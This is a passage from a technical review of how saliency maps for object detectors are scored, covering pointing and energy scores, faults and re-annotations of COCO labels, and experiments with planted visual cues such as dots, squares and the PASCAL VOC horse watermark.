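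Nguyen and colleagues suggest that G-CAME may miss the exact features behind a decision because it relies on aggregated activity inside the network. But its Gaussian mask explains the high pointing and energy scores more directly. The mask fades out everything far from the centre of the detected object, so it tends to pull the map's peak towards the middle of the box. In this respect G-CAME resembles the dot. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes the general point that a method can raise its score by forcing saliency onto the object, regardless of how the model behaves.

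The experiment doesn't include G-CAME without the mask, so it can't show how much the mask contributes. Scoring the mask by itself would also help. If the Gaussian mask alone scored about 96%, the gradients and feature maps would be adding almost nothing to the pointing score.

D-CLOSE and D-RISE are masking methods, which gives them an advantage on pixel-removal tests, so G-CAME's low scores on those tests are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

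G-CAME's 96.13% may not be comparable with the dot's 100%, or its energy score of 70.11% with that of a painted box, because Nguyen and colleagues don't say which detections they scored or whether they required any minimum overlap with the annotations. If they included poorly placed boxes, the dot would miss some objects too.

### Boxes and outlines give different scores

A rectangular box around a bicycle contains a lot of background, which the outline mostly excludes. Petsiuk and colleagues scored the same maps both ways, using all of YOLOv3's detections on COCO's 2017 validation images:

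| Method | Pointing score with boxes | Pointing score with outlines |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.9656 | 0.8458 |
| Plain gradients | 0.7304 | 0.5195 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5232 | 0.4209 |

For the same detector, 3.4% of D-RISE's maps missed when scored against COCO's boxes, and 15.4% of the same maps missed when scored against its outlines. The outlines lie inside the boxes, so about 12% of the maps peaked inside the box but off the object.

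The score counts a peak just outside the outline as a miss, whatever the cause. D-RISE's coarse grid may have blurred the map enough to move its peak off a thin object, the detector may have used the background there, or the outline itself could be wrong.

D-RISE's high score with boxes is still some evidence that detectors use the objects. D-RISE has no mask that draws the map towards the centre of the box, so its peak could have landed outside it, on a tap or a ski pole. For most of these detections, the region with the largest measured effect was inside the box. But the pointing game scores only the peak, so a detector that depends heavily on context could still produce this result.

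Yamauchi and colleagues used both boxes and outlines for 1,000 DETR detections on COCO. They included only detections with a class score above 0.7 and an IoU above 0.8, so the results can be compared with the dot and the painted box. The last two rows of this table come from the geometry above, not from their experiment:

| Map | Pointing, boxes | Pointing, outlines | Energy, boxes | Energy, outlines |
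|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.321 | 0.242 | 0.194 | 0.133 |
| D-RISE | 0.889 | 0.769 | 0.130 | 0.079 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.618 | 0.490 | 0.314 | 0.224 |
| ODAM | 0.602 | 0.455 | 0.315 | 0.215 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.721 | 0.585 | 0.320 | 0.220 |
| VX-CODE, adding patches | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.520 | 0.351 |
| VX-CODE, removing patches | 0.965 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 0.443 |
| Painted predicted box | not applicable | not applicable | above 0.8 | depends on shape |
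| Dot at the predicted centre | 1 | depends on shape | 1 | depends on shape |

With boxes, the dot beats every real method on both scores. The painted box also beats the best energy score from a real method, 0.644, by a wide margin. The painted box contains no information about which pixels the detector used, so its higher score doesn't make it a better explanation.

Switching from boxes to outlines can also change which method scores higher. ODAM's energy score is 0.001 higher than SSGrad-CAM's with boxes, but 0.009 lower with outlines. Both gaps are small, and a study that used only one kind of annotation could easily overstate either one.

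VX-CODE has a built-in advantage on these scores. If the detected box covers no more than a fifth of the image, the method considers only patches within an area that extends beyond each side of the box by a seventh of the image's width or height. This saves time, but distant context can't receive any saliency, even if the detector used it.

On all four scores, the version that removes patches does better than the version that adds them. In the earlier surfboard example, it highlighted the board but not the sea, and maps that match the annotated object score higher. Yamauchi and colleagues warn that these scores measure how well a map locates the object, not how faithful it is.

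### EIVE's near-perfect score

EIVE, which builds its maps from attention weights, has a pointing score of 0.9956 and an energy score of 0.9163 with Deformable DETR on COCO. Xiang and colleagues got these scores without training EIVE to draw maps inside annotated boxes. They took a detector already trained on COCO, kept its weights fixed, and combined its attention weights with a formula that has no trained parts of its own.

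Every method in the study still takes the annotated object as its target. EIVE uses the object's annotated box and class to choose a query and to decide how much weight to give each layer. The map itself comes from the detector's attention and is not a copy of the box. But a method that only filled in the target box it was given would score 100% on both tests.

Xiang and colleagues also make a high score easier by scoring only correct detections with an IoU above 0.5, as in their pixel-removal tests. A dot at the centre of each predicted box would therefore score 100%, slightly more than EIVE. A map that evenly fills the predicted box would have an energy score above 0.5, while ODAM, the best of EIVE's five competitors on this detector, scores 0.301.

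These choices may also help explain why D-RISE's pointing score for DETR on COCO is only 0.593 in this study but 0.889 in Yamauchi and colleagues' study, which required better detections and explained the predicted box instead of the annotated one.

EIVE's own scores vary considerably between detectors:

| Detector | EIVE pointing score | EIVE energy score | ODAM pointing score | ODAM energy score |
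|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.8475 | 0.7736 | 0.5976 | 0.2567 |
| Conditional DETR | 0.8872 | 0.7952 | 0.7742 | 0.3498 |
| DAB-DETR | 0.9047 | 0.8120 | 0.6829 | 0.3210 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.9956 | 0.9163 | 0.7506 | 0.3010 |
| DINO | 0.7263 | 0.7591 | 0.8192 | 0.3468 |

The detector's design could partly explain the near-perfect result. In Deformable DETR, each query draws information from a small set of points instead of the whole image, so its attention maps may already be compact. But DINO also works this way, and EIVE's pointing score on DINO is lower than ODAM's.

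The formula that combines the layers has a large effect on the energy score. Xiang and colleagues tried four formulas on the same Deformable DETR model. A simple average of the layers gave an energy score of 0.7452, and the full formula gave 0.9163. The pointing score barely changed, from 0.9951 to 0.9956. Since the model was the same, the higher energy score can't mean that the detector relied more on the objects.

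Xiang and colleagues note that some layers may focus on the object's surroundings. If the detector gathers evidence from context in just one or two layers, the full formula will tend to hide that evidence, because it gives more weight to regions that many layers highlight. Hiding it will improve the energy score.

A separate experiment used annotated boxes to train the attention, by adding a penalty during detector training for attention far from the annotated object. For Deformable DETR with 800-pixel images, this raised the energy score from 0.7948 to 0.9381, the detector's mAP from 0.382 to 0.396, and the insertion score for class confidence from 0.327 to 0.357. The penalty may therefore have improved the detector as well as making its maps tidier. But the energy score measures almost exactly what the penalty trains for, so it is a poor way to judge whether the new maps are more faithful.

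The same study shows that a map can do badly in the pointing game but well when pixels are restored. On DETR, VPS scored 0.277 in the pointing game, against 0.848 for EIVE, but had a slightly better insertion score for class confidence, 0.238 against 0.229. On Deformable DETR, VPS beat ODAM on both insertion and deletion for class confidence, although ODAM's pointing score was more than twice as high. VPS has an advantage on insertion and deletion because it searches for regions that support the detection. Still, the regions it ranked highest did help restore the detector's confidence, so many of the peaks that the pointing game counted as misses may have marked evidence that the detector could use.

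## What re-annotated datasets reveal about the labels

The pointing game and the energy pointing game use COCO's annotations as ground truth, so errors in the annotations carry over into the scores. Since 2023, several teams have re-annotated COCO's images. Their versions differ from the original, and from each other, in how many objects are marked in an image and where each object's boundary is drawn.

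### How workers annotated COCO

Lin and colleagues paid crowd workers to annotate the images in three stages:

1. Eight workers looked at each image and listed the categories it contained, by dragging an icon onto one example of each. A single worker's vote was enough to put a category on the list.
2. For each category on the list, eight workers marked the individual objects with crosses. Each worker could mark up to ten objects per category.
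3. One worker drew an outline around each marked object by clicking points along its edge. Three to five others checked the outline, and two rejections sent the object back for a new one.

Drawing 1,000 outlines took about 22 hours, or 79 seconds each, and the team used one worker per outline to save money.

Some COCO images contain dozens of objects of one category, such as a truckload of bananas. After outlining 10 to 15 of them, workers painted over the rest as a single "crowd" region. COCO's official scoring ignores these regions, so a detection inside one does not affect the detector's score.

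Using eight workers made it unlikely that all of them would miss a whole category. If each worker has at least a 50% chance of spotting it, all eight will miss it at most 0.5⁸ of the time, or 0.4%. This assumes that workers miss things independently, but a tiny or half-hidden object is hard for everyone to see. The calculation also covers only whether workers notice a category, so an image can have "apple" on its list while most of its apples have no outline.

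### Faults in the original annotations

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of outlines in COCO's 2017 edition and found five recurring faults:

- Edges are coarse, because straight lines join the points that workers clicked.
- Outlines have no holes. The drawing tool could not erase the inside of a shape, so the outline of a pair of scissors includes the gaps in the handles.
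- Workers treated objects in front inconsistently. Some outlines of a television include the figurines standing before it, while others go around them.
- Some apples and doughnuts have no outline, and some single outlines cover several bananas or dogs.
- In the validation set, 410 pairs of outlines overlap with an IoU above 0.8. Often both mark the same object under different labels, such as "chair" and "couch" for an armchair, or "cow" and "sheep" for a calf.

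Coarse edges and filled holes mainly affect the outlines. A box depends only on an object's outermost points, so cutting out the gaps in a scissor handle leaves the box unchanged. Missing, merged and duplicate objects also affect the boxes.

The duplicates arose because outlines were never compared across categories. If an armchair is labelled both "chair" and "couch", a detector that returns only "chair" gets one correct detection and one missed couch.

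### The same detector on two sets of annotations

*Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sama-COCO, a set of new annotations for all 123,287 of COCO's training and validation images. Workers started from the original annotations and could keep, change or delete them. Their instructions were to draw tight outlines, to mark individual objects before resorting to crowd regions, and to ignore anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Some workers deleted existing annotations of these tiny objects, and others left them.

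The team trained a Faster R-CNN on each version with the same settings, then tested both detectors on both validation sets:

| Training annotations | Test annotations | mAP for boxes | mAP for outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| Sama-COCO | COCO | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| COCO | Sama-COCO | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| Sama-COCO | Sama-COCO | 40.9 | 38.9 |

On each test set, the detector trained on that set's style of annotation scored about two mAP points higher. The images were identical, so part of an mAP score reflects how well a detector has learned the annotators' habits. The gap appears for both boxes and outlines, and is slightly larger for outlines. Zimmermann and colleagues give one figure for each pairing of training and test annotations, and no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

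They also scored each set of annotations as if it were a detector's output, treating the other set as correct. For boxes, COCO's annotations got an mAP of 47.0 against Sama-COCO's, and Sama-COCO's got 48.3 against COCO's. For small objects, the figures were only 33.0 and 35.6. The two sets disagreed this much even though Sama-COCO's workers could see the original annotations.

Some detectors score higher than this on COCO, so these figures are not an upper limit for detectors. One reason is that annotations have no confidence scores. If two sets of annotations have 100 boxes each and 80 match, with the mismatches spread evenly through the list, precision stays near 0.8 until recall reaches 0.8, and average precision is about 0.64. A detector with the same boxes could give its 20 mismatches the lowest confidence scores and reach 0.80. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the two actual sets of annotations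 scored 62.4 and 64.1 against each other, roughly what we would expect if one box in five were mismatched.

### COCO-ReM and the quality of outlines

Singh and colleagues made COCO-ReM ("refined masks"), a version of COCO that corrects the faults they had found. They redrew the outlines with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object that a user marks with a point or a box. They also added missing objects from LVIS, a dataset that labels the same images with far more categories. They then checked the redrawn validation outlines by eye and corrected nearly 900 of them.

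The validation set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689, of which 6,135 came from LVIS and 1,056 from the output of detectors trained on LVIS. About 2,000 outlines in the new set have holes.

The team then scored fifty published models on how well their predicted outlines matched each version. All fifty scored higher on COCO-ReM, although they had been trained on the original annotations. The leading model gained 7.7 points. Models that produce outlines from queries, much as DETR produces boxes, overtook several that draw an outline inside a predicted box.

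In COCO-ReM, replacing only the outlines raised the average score of four strong models from 49.6 to 57.3. Importing objects from LVIS lowered it to 55.6, and the remaining corrections left it at 55.5. The models scored about the same on the old and new labels at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and gained most at 0.75 and above, where small differences along the edge matter. These results concern outlines rather than boxes, so they give little reason to doubt rankings based on boxes.

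Since SAM produced most of the new outlines, models that produce similar outlines may have an advantage. Singh and colleagues show examples in which a model produces visibly sharper outlines than one it overtook in the new ranking. They also cite an earlier study in which people preferred SAM's outlines to those of a model that scored higher on COCO. This evidence supports the new ranking but doesn't rule out some advantage from similarity to SAM.

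The four models did worse on COCO-ReM than on the original COCO annotations for 11 of the 80 categories, including scissors and dining tables. They had learned from the original annotations to fill in the holes in scissor handles and to include objects on a table as part of the table.

### Newer work on missing objects

For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) annotated COCO's 5,000 validation images and the training and validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012 from scratch. Three workers in turn marked every object of a class with a point. Two workers then drew or corrected a box for each point, and at least 11 voted on its class. The number of labeled objects rose by 40% in COCO, from 36,781 to 51,487, and by 8.6% in VOC, from 31,561 to 34,262.

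The change varied greatly between COCO's classes:

| Class | Original boxes | New boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 371 | 2,039 |
| Apple | 239 | 1,186 |
| Book | 1,161 | 3,218 |
| Person | 11,004 | 16,667 |
| Skis | 241 | 256 |
| Sink | 225 | 226 |
| Television | 288 | 172 |
| Hot dog | 127 | 54 |

Many of the added objects come from crowd regions, which Penquitt and colleagues split into individual objects, so not all of the additions correct oversights. They had experts review 600 images from each dataset and count the visible objects with no box. The experts found 13.1% of these objects missing from the original COCO annotations and 6.1% from the new ones. If those rates held for the whole set, the new count would be only about 8% higher than the old one, so the different treatment of crowds may explain much of the 40% rise.

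VOC had a higher rate of missing objects than COCO. Its rate was 18.6% originally and 9.3% after the new annotation, so the small rise in its object count doesn't mean the original labels were nearly complete.

The new COCO annotations also missed some objects. They had no counterpart for 3,057 of the original boxes, and when the team reviewed those boxes, it found that two-thirds marked valid objects. Some of the decreases in the table may therefore be due to missed objects. Others reflect the team's stricter rule of keeping an object only if one class received more than half of the vote.

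Across all objects in COCO, the team found 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and 254 with the wrong class. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had at least 80% support, they found more badly placed boxes (3,497) than missing ones (2,685), although the paper describes missing boxes as the dominant fault in every setting. The paper counts a box as badly placed when the new box overlaps an original box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. In a crowded scene, some of those overlaps may involve a neighbouring object.

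All six detectors the team tested scored lower on the new COCO boxes. Grounding DINO fell from 56.9 to 52.1 and YOLOv8-L from 51.7 to 47.8. The additional small objects account for much of this drop. Grounding DINO's score for small objects fell from 40.1 to 28.0, while its score for large ones rose slightly, from 72.6 to 72.9. The ranking stayed almost the same; only two pairs of adjacent detectors swapped places.

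Scores fell here but rose on COCO-ReM because COCO-ReM mostly sharpened the outlines models had to match, while the new boxes here added many more small objects for detectors to find.

In *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025) corrected annotations with software instead of human labelling. Their version, MJ-COCO, has over 200,000 more annotations of small objects than the original. It would be a poor choice for testing some saliency methods. One step of the correction uses Grad-CAM to adjust the boxes, so scoring Grad-CAM maps against them would be partly circular.

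### Whether a tap is part of a sink

Adding missing objects doesn't settle where an object ends. Petsiuk and colleagues found high average saliency for sinks around the tap, outside the annotated box, yet the number of sinks barely changed in the new annotations.

Petsiuk and colleagues averaged YOLOv3's saliency maps over the roughly 40,000 images of COCO's 2014 validation set, using 5,000 masks per image. At their reported speed of 70 seconds per image, this would take one graphics card about a month. For Faster R-CNN, which is slower, they used 5,000 images and 2,000 masks per image.

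Some of the average maps showed which part of an object mattered. For people, saliency was highest on the upper body. For giraffes, it covered the whole animal, in both left-facing and right-facing poses.

Averaging works well for taps because they are nearly always in the same place relative to the sink. Ski poles may be on either side of the skis and at any angle, so their saliency would blur into the background even if every detection depended on them. An average can also hide variation. Moderate saliency above the sink could mean that the tap matters a little in every photograph or a lot in half of them. Petsiuk and colleagues checked for such mixtures by clustering the maps, and the most unusual pattern they found was mirror images in separate clusters.

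The maps also don't show whether the tap helps the detector to recognise the sink or to place its box. D-RISE's similarity score combines class and position, so a mask that covers the tap could lower the score by shifting the top edge of the box.

Whether the tap counts as context depends on the labelling rule. Suppose that a map for one sink puts 45% of its saliency on the basin, 35% on the tap and 20% elsewhere, with its highest pixel on the tap:

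| Labelling rule | Energy score | Pointing game | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink is the basin | 0.45 | Miss | The detector relies on context |
| The sink is the basin and the tap | 0.80 | Hit | The detector relies on the object |

The detector, the photograph and the map are the same in both rows. COCO's creators don't appear to have settled the matter in writing, since Penquitt and colleagues had no explicit COCO labelling policy to work from and wrote their own after studying the existing annotations. Lin and colleagues discussed parts of objects, such as faces and wheels, but left them for future work.

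An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking whether hiding the tap weakens the detection. As long as the detector stays the same, the answer doesn't depend on whether the tap counts as part of the sink. But retraining the detector on different labels can change the answer. If the basin is 60 pixels high and the tap adds another 40, a detector trained on boxes that include the tap would learn to draw boxes 100 pixels high. If hiding the tap shrank the box to the height of the basin, with its width unchanged, the IoU with the original box would be 0.6. The tap would then matter to the detection partly because the annotators had included it.

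It is therefore more informative to report that a detector uses taps to find sinks than to report that it uses context.

### Which detections a study includes

Saliency studies that score only correct detections leave out every unannotated object. Going by the new counts, this would exclude most of the carrots and apples in COCO's validation images, but almost none of the sinks.

A strict threshold, such as the IoU of 0.8 that Yamauchi and colleagues require for their pointing and energy scores, also makes small errors in the annotated boxes matter. Suppose an object exactly fits a 100 by 100 pixel square, but its annotated box is 6 pixels too large on every side. A detector that returns the exact square has an IoU of 10,000 / 12,544, or 0.797, with the annotation. The detection misses the 0.8 threshold even though its box is more accurate than the annotator's. The sample of scored detections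 will therefore be biased towards those that share the annotators' habits, which detectors trained on COCO could have learned from its labels.

### Which pixels count as a hit

Zimmermann and colleagues show a photograph of a person wearing a tie. COCO's outline of the person includes the tie, while Sama-COCO's goes around it. If the saliency map for the person peaks on the tie, the peak counts as a hit with COCO's outline and a miss with Sama-COCO's, but it counts as a hit with either dataset's bounding box.

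Correcting the outlines could raise or lower a pointing score. About 12% of D-RISE's maps for YOLOv3 peaked inside the annotated box but outside the outline. Some of those peaks may lie on parts of the object that a coarse outline cut off, and a better outline would turn them into hits. Excluding the plates from the outline of a dining table would turn some hits into misses. Splitting one outline around a bunch of bananas into several would do the same if the map had peaked on the wrong banana.

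Most scores would probably change little with the new outlines, since Singh and colleagues found that most of them overlap the old ones almost completely. The larger differences are in classes with holes, thin parts or other objects in front of them, such as scissors, forks and dining tables. But Singh, Zimmermann, Penquitt and their colleagues used their annotations to score detectors, not saliency maps, so their results don't show how much a pointing score would change or whether saliency methods would rank differently.

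That comparison would take little work, since a researcher could score existing maps against both the old and new outlines. The researcher would have to use the same detections for both, because if the new annotations also changed which detections counted as correct, it would be unclear how much of the difference in scores came from the outlines.

### False positives that are real objects

When a detector finds an apple that no annotator marked, the usual scoring rules count it as a false positive. A researcher might then make a saliency map to find out what misled the detector, and the map might highlight the real apple that the annotators missed.

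A detector's most confident "errors" are often faults in the annotations. Penquitt and colleagues took the boxes that Grounding DINO predicted on COCO but that the original annotations counted as wrong. Only about 2% of these boxes pointed to a real annotation fault, since detectors produce many weak candidates. Among boxes above the best confidence cut-off, the share rose to 38%. This figure counts annotation boxes that were badly placed or wrongly labelled as well as missing ones, and an IoU of 0.1 was enough for a match. Even so, anyone who picks confident errors to explain should first check the photograph for an annotation fault.

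The official COCO code ignores detections inside crowd regions, but a saliency study that uses its own code to match boxes may count those detections as errors.

### Objects that fit two classes or none

The classes in COCO and PASCAL VOC are meant to be mutually exclusive, so each object should have one correct label. The armchairs with two labels show that the classes sometimes overlap. If an armchair is labelled only "chair", a detection of "couch" counts as a misclassification. When a detector called a television a microwave, Petsiuk and colleagues compared the saliency maps for the two labels. The same comparison for the armchair might reveal more about an annotator's choice than about a fault in the detector.

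How a question is presented to annotators can also affect the label. Penquitt and colleagues showed workers kitchen objects such as cups, bowls and knives. A class received 90% of the votes on average when the screen suggested it, and 73% when workers chose without a suggestion.

Other objects have no label at all. Lin and colleagues chose COCO's classes from 272 candidates, which included neither taps nor ski poles. They later dropped plates and desks because workers confused them with bowls and dining tables. So a program that sums saliency by annotated object can measure how much of a map for skis falls on the skier, but it must count the poles as background, along with the snow.

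### LVIS and Open Images

Labeling more categories covers more of each scene but makes complete annotation impractical. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) set out to label more than 1,000 categories in COCO's images without checking every category in every image. For each category, they collected one set of images in which workers marked every example and another in which workers confirmed that there were none. Detections of a category count toward the score only in its two sets of images.

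LVIS workers couldn't mark every example in about 9% of the cases where a category was present in an image, usually because of crowds. LVIS flags these cases, and its scoring doesn't penalise extra detections in them. This helps researchers study false positives, because detecting an apple that has no label counts as an error only in images where someone has checked for apples.

The same design makes LVIS harder to use for measuring context. If part of a saliency map falls on an unlabeled area, that area may contain an object of a category that nobody checked for in that image. Missing labels are much less common in COCO for its 80 classes, although the re-annotations show that there are still many.

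LVIS also lets one object have several labels. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer, and a canoe is also a boat. Gupta and colleagues expect a detector to return both the specific label and the general one. They merge synonyms such as "backpack" and "rucksack" into one category.

Overlapping labels cause a problem for D-RISE's similarity score. Suppose that a detector gives a canoe a probability of 0.9 for "canoe" and 0.9 for "boat", and that the target is "canoe" alone, written as 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The cosine similarity is:

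0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.71

If a mask hides something that supports only "boat", and the probability of "boat" falls to 0.1, the similarity rises to 0.99. D-RISE would then treat the hidden pixels as evidence against "canoe", although the probability of "canoe" hasn't changed. Tracking only the probability of "canoe" would avoid this.

Open Images, a dataset of 1.9 million images with boxes for 600 categories, has also limited its checks to certain categories in each image since its fourth version. According to Gupta and colleagues, its creators used image classifiers to choose which images to annotate for each category. The chosen images may therefore over-represent objects that classifiers already recognise easily. Open Images also allows a single "group of" box for five or more objects. With such a box, the pointing game can't show whether a map highlights the object the detector found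 or the one beside it.

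## Detectors trained with a planted cue

No dataset contains the correct saliency map for a detector, but an experimenter can create a situation in which part of the correct map is known. The method has three steps:

1. Add an artificial mark to the training images wherever certain objects appear, and train the detector on them.
2. Confirm that the detector uses the mark, by removing it, moving it, or adding it where it doesn't belong.
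3. Make saliency maps for detections in marked images and check whether they highlight the mark.

The second step is necessary because a network may ignore a cue in its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check this for image classifiers with a score. They add the mark to unmarked images that the model assigns to other classes. The score is the fraction of these images that switch to the class that had the mark in training. They count a model as relying on the mark if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every mark they test.

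### Coloured dots on COCO

Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot on the top-left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in COCO, and a yellow dot on the top-right corner of the box around every stop sign. They trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then tested it on ordinary COCO images. Accuracy fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, and the other classes were unaffected. These drops are relative, so an average precision of 60 would fall to about 53. The detector had learned to use the dots, but it could still find hydrants and stop signs fairly well without them.

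Moving the dots gave more direct evidence. When the blue dot was some distance from a hydrant, the detector found a hydrant where there was only background, and labelled a real hydrant as a bottle. When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. The dot had always marked a corner of the box during training, so the detector used it to place two of the box's edges.

The D-RISE map for the false hydrant highlighted the dot. Petsiuk and colleagues also added a yellow dot to another photograph, which showed a red stop sign with a blue sign below it. The detector found the real stop sign but also reported the blue sign as a stop sign. Only the map for the false detection highlighted the dot. The paper does not report removing the dot and running the detector again, which would have shown whether the real detection depended on it.

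The hydrant labelled as a bottle is harder to interpret. The paper's text attributes the label to the top of the hydrant, which looks like the top of a bottle, but the figure's caption attributes it to the dot. So people can disagree about what a map shows even when they planted the cue themselves.

The average saliency maps for both classes also had a bright spot in the corner where the dot had been during training. Someone who knew nothing about the dots might well have noticed that spot. But the evidence for individual detections is limited to a few examples. Petsiuk and colleagues don't report how often the maps highlighted a dot that had caused an error, or whether Grad-CAM or plain gradients would have found the dots too.

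### One square for seven classes

Yamauchi and colleagues trained a DETR detector to depend much more heavily on its planted cue. They used seven PASCAL VOC classes: aeroplane, bird, bottle, bus, dog, motorbike and sofa. In about 70% of the data, they placed a square just outside the upper-right corner of the object's box. The rest contained objects from the same classes with no square and no annotations, so the training treated those objects as background. In effect, the detector learned to report an object from these classes only if there was a square beside it.

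The detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 83.41 on test images with the square and 34.73 on the original images, a relative drop of 58%. The detector must also have used the objects, because it could not distinguish a dog from a bus by the square, which was the same for every class.

A good map should therefore highlight both the square and the object. The table gives insertion and deletion scores averaged over the seven classes, with 50 detections per class, and describes the example maps that Yamauchi and colleagues discuss:

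| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | What the example maps highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.713 | 0.019 | Only the square |
| D-RISE | 0.686 | 0.015 | Only the square |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.801 | 0.045 | Almost the whole box for an aeroplane |
| VX-CODE | 0.867 | 0.036 | The square and the object |

D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ left the object out of their example maps but still beat VX-CODE on deletion for all seven classes, because removing the square alone ruins the detection. Without the planted square, a researcher who looked only at deletion scores might have concluded that these two methods gave the most faithful maps.

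D-RISE may favour the square because of how it hides parts of the image. Suppose the square fits in one cell of the mask, the aeroplane covers four cells, and the detector needs the square and any one of the aeroplane's cells. Each cell is visible in half of the masks. Hiding the square always destroys the detection, which lowers the average score by 15/16, or 0.94. Hiding one aeroplane cell matters only if the square is visible and the other three aeroplane cells are hidden, so it lowers the average score by 1/2 × 1/8, or 0.06. The square looks 15 times as important as any part of the aeroplane, even though the detector needs both. D-RISE measures the average effects correctly, but a viewer would probably conclude that the detector ignores the aeroplane.

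VX-CODE avoids this problem because it looks for patches that jointly affect the detection, but its high insertion score is partly a result of how it chooses patches. A more direct test would measure how much of each map's saliency falls on the square and how much on the object. Yamauchi and colleagues don't report this, so the claim that VX-CODE finds both cues rests mainly on examples.

Such a test would have to use the known position of the square. The annotated box excludes the square, so a correct map would get low pointing and energy scores, as happened with the ski poles. The dots on COCO cause the same problem. If a dot is centred on the corner of a box, only a quarter of it lies inside, so a map that correctly highlights only the dot would have an energy score of about 0.25.

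### The watermark on PASCAL VOC horses

PASCAL VOC contains a similar cue that nobody planted. About a fifth of its horse photographs have a source tag, a line of text in the lower-left corner. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images were collected automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that a classifier was using the tag. On VOC 2007, they compared a deep neural network with an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small image features statistically. Both were very accurate on horses. For some images, maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the tag for the Fisher vector model.

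They then confirmed this by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's horse score but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone because they show how each model's output changes when the tag changes.

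The two models learned from the same dataset, so the tag's presence in the data doesn't establish that a particular model uses it. A deep network can also learn to use the tag in a different task. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a network learned to tell VOC horse photographs from ImageNet photographs, and its maps highlighted the tag as well as bars, grids and fences. None of these models was an object detector. A detector has to place a box around the horse, and a tag in the corner of the photograph helps little with that, though it could still raise the score for "horse".

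Someone inspecting maps one at a time can miss such cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar maps so that a person can examine each group. For the Fisher vector model, it found four groups of horse images. In one, the model used the horse and rider. In another, it used hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The last two groups contained the tag in portrait and landscape photographs.

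The same analysis found that the deep network relied on an unexpected cue. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain blue sky at their borders, which gave the padding a recognisable pattern, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had previously inspected maps for all 20 VOC classes by hand without noticing this. The padding shows that a map for a single test image doesn't expose every cue. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that, in the extreme case, one such map can expose a model's reliance on a copyright tag, which is plausible for a line of text in a corner.

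### Why COCO might still contain such cues

Petsiuk and colleagues clustered their D-RISE maps for COCO to look for a cue like the VOC watermark and found none. This makes it less likely that the detectors they tested often relied on a small mark in a fixed position beside the object. It is weaker evidence against reliance on other kinds of cue.

One reason is that a watermark in the corner of the photograph would appear in a different place in each crop, or fall outside it, if Petsiuk and colleagues clustered the same crops that they used for their average maps. Rare cues are also hard to find this way. Every hydrant in the dot experiment had a dot at the same corner during training, which helps explain why the average map showed the dot so clearly. If a detector used a mark that appeared beside only a fifth of the objects, the spot in the average map would be roughly a fifth as bright.

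The result also depends on what people consider anomalous. A tap beside a sink is a cue outside the annotated box, but it doesn't look like a flaw in the dataset. A useful control would be to put dots on only a fifth of the hydrants, train a new detector, confirm that it uses the dots, and check whether clustering finds them.

### Cues that the examiner doesn't know about

Planted marks are easier to find than many natural cues. They are small, have sharp edges and appear in a chosen place, and the experimenter knows what to look for. In the D-RISE example above, the square stood out because it fitted in one cell. If the second cue were snow spread over twelve cells, any one of which was enough for the detector, hiding a single cell would lower the average score by less than 0.001. The snow would then be almost invisible on the map, even if the detector needed it.

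Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps reveal cues that the examiner doesn't know about. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always went with one class. They compared maps from these models with maps from normal models using structural similarity (SSIM). The results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays were:

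| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, compared with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Model that ignores the tag, compared with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models compared with each other, on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

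The first row shows that the maps can help confirm a suspicion about a visible tag. The second row shows the risk of false alarms, since the maps also resembled the tag when the model did not use it. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the score was even higher for the model that did not use the tag (0.76) than for the model that did (0.71). The tag's sharp edges may be partly responsible, as in the randomisation tests. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the examiner knew about it.

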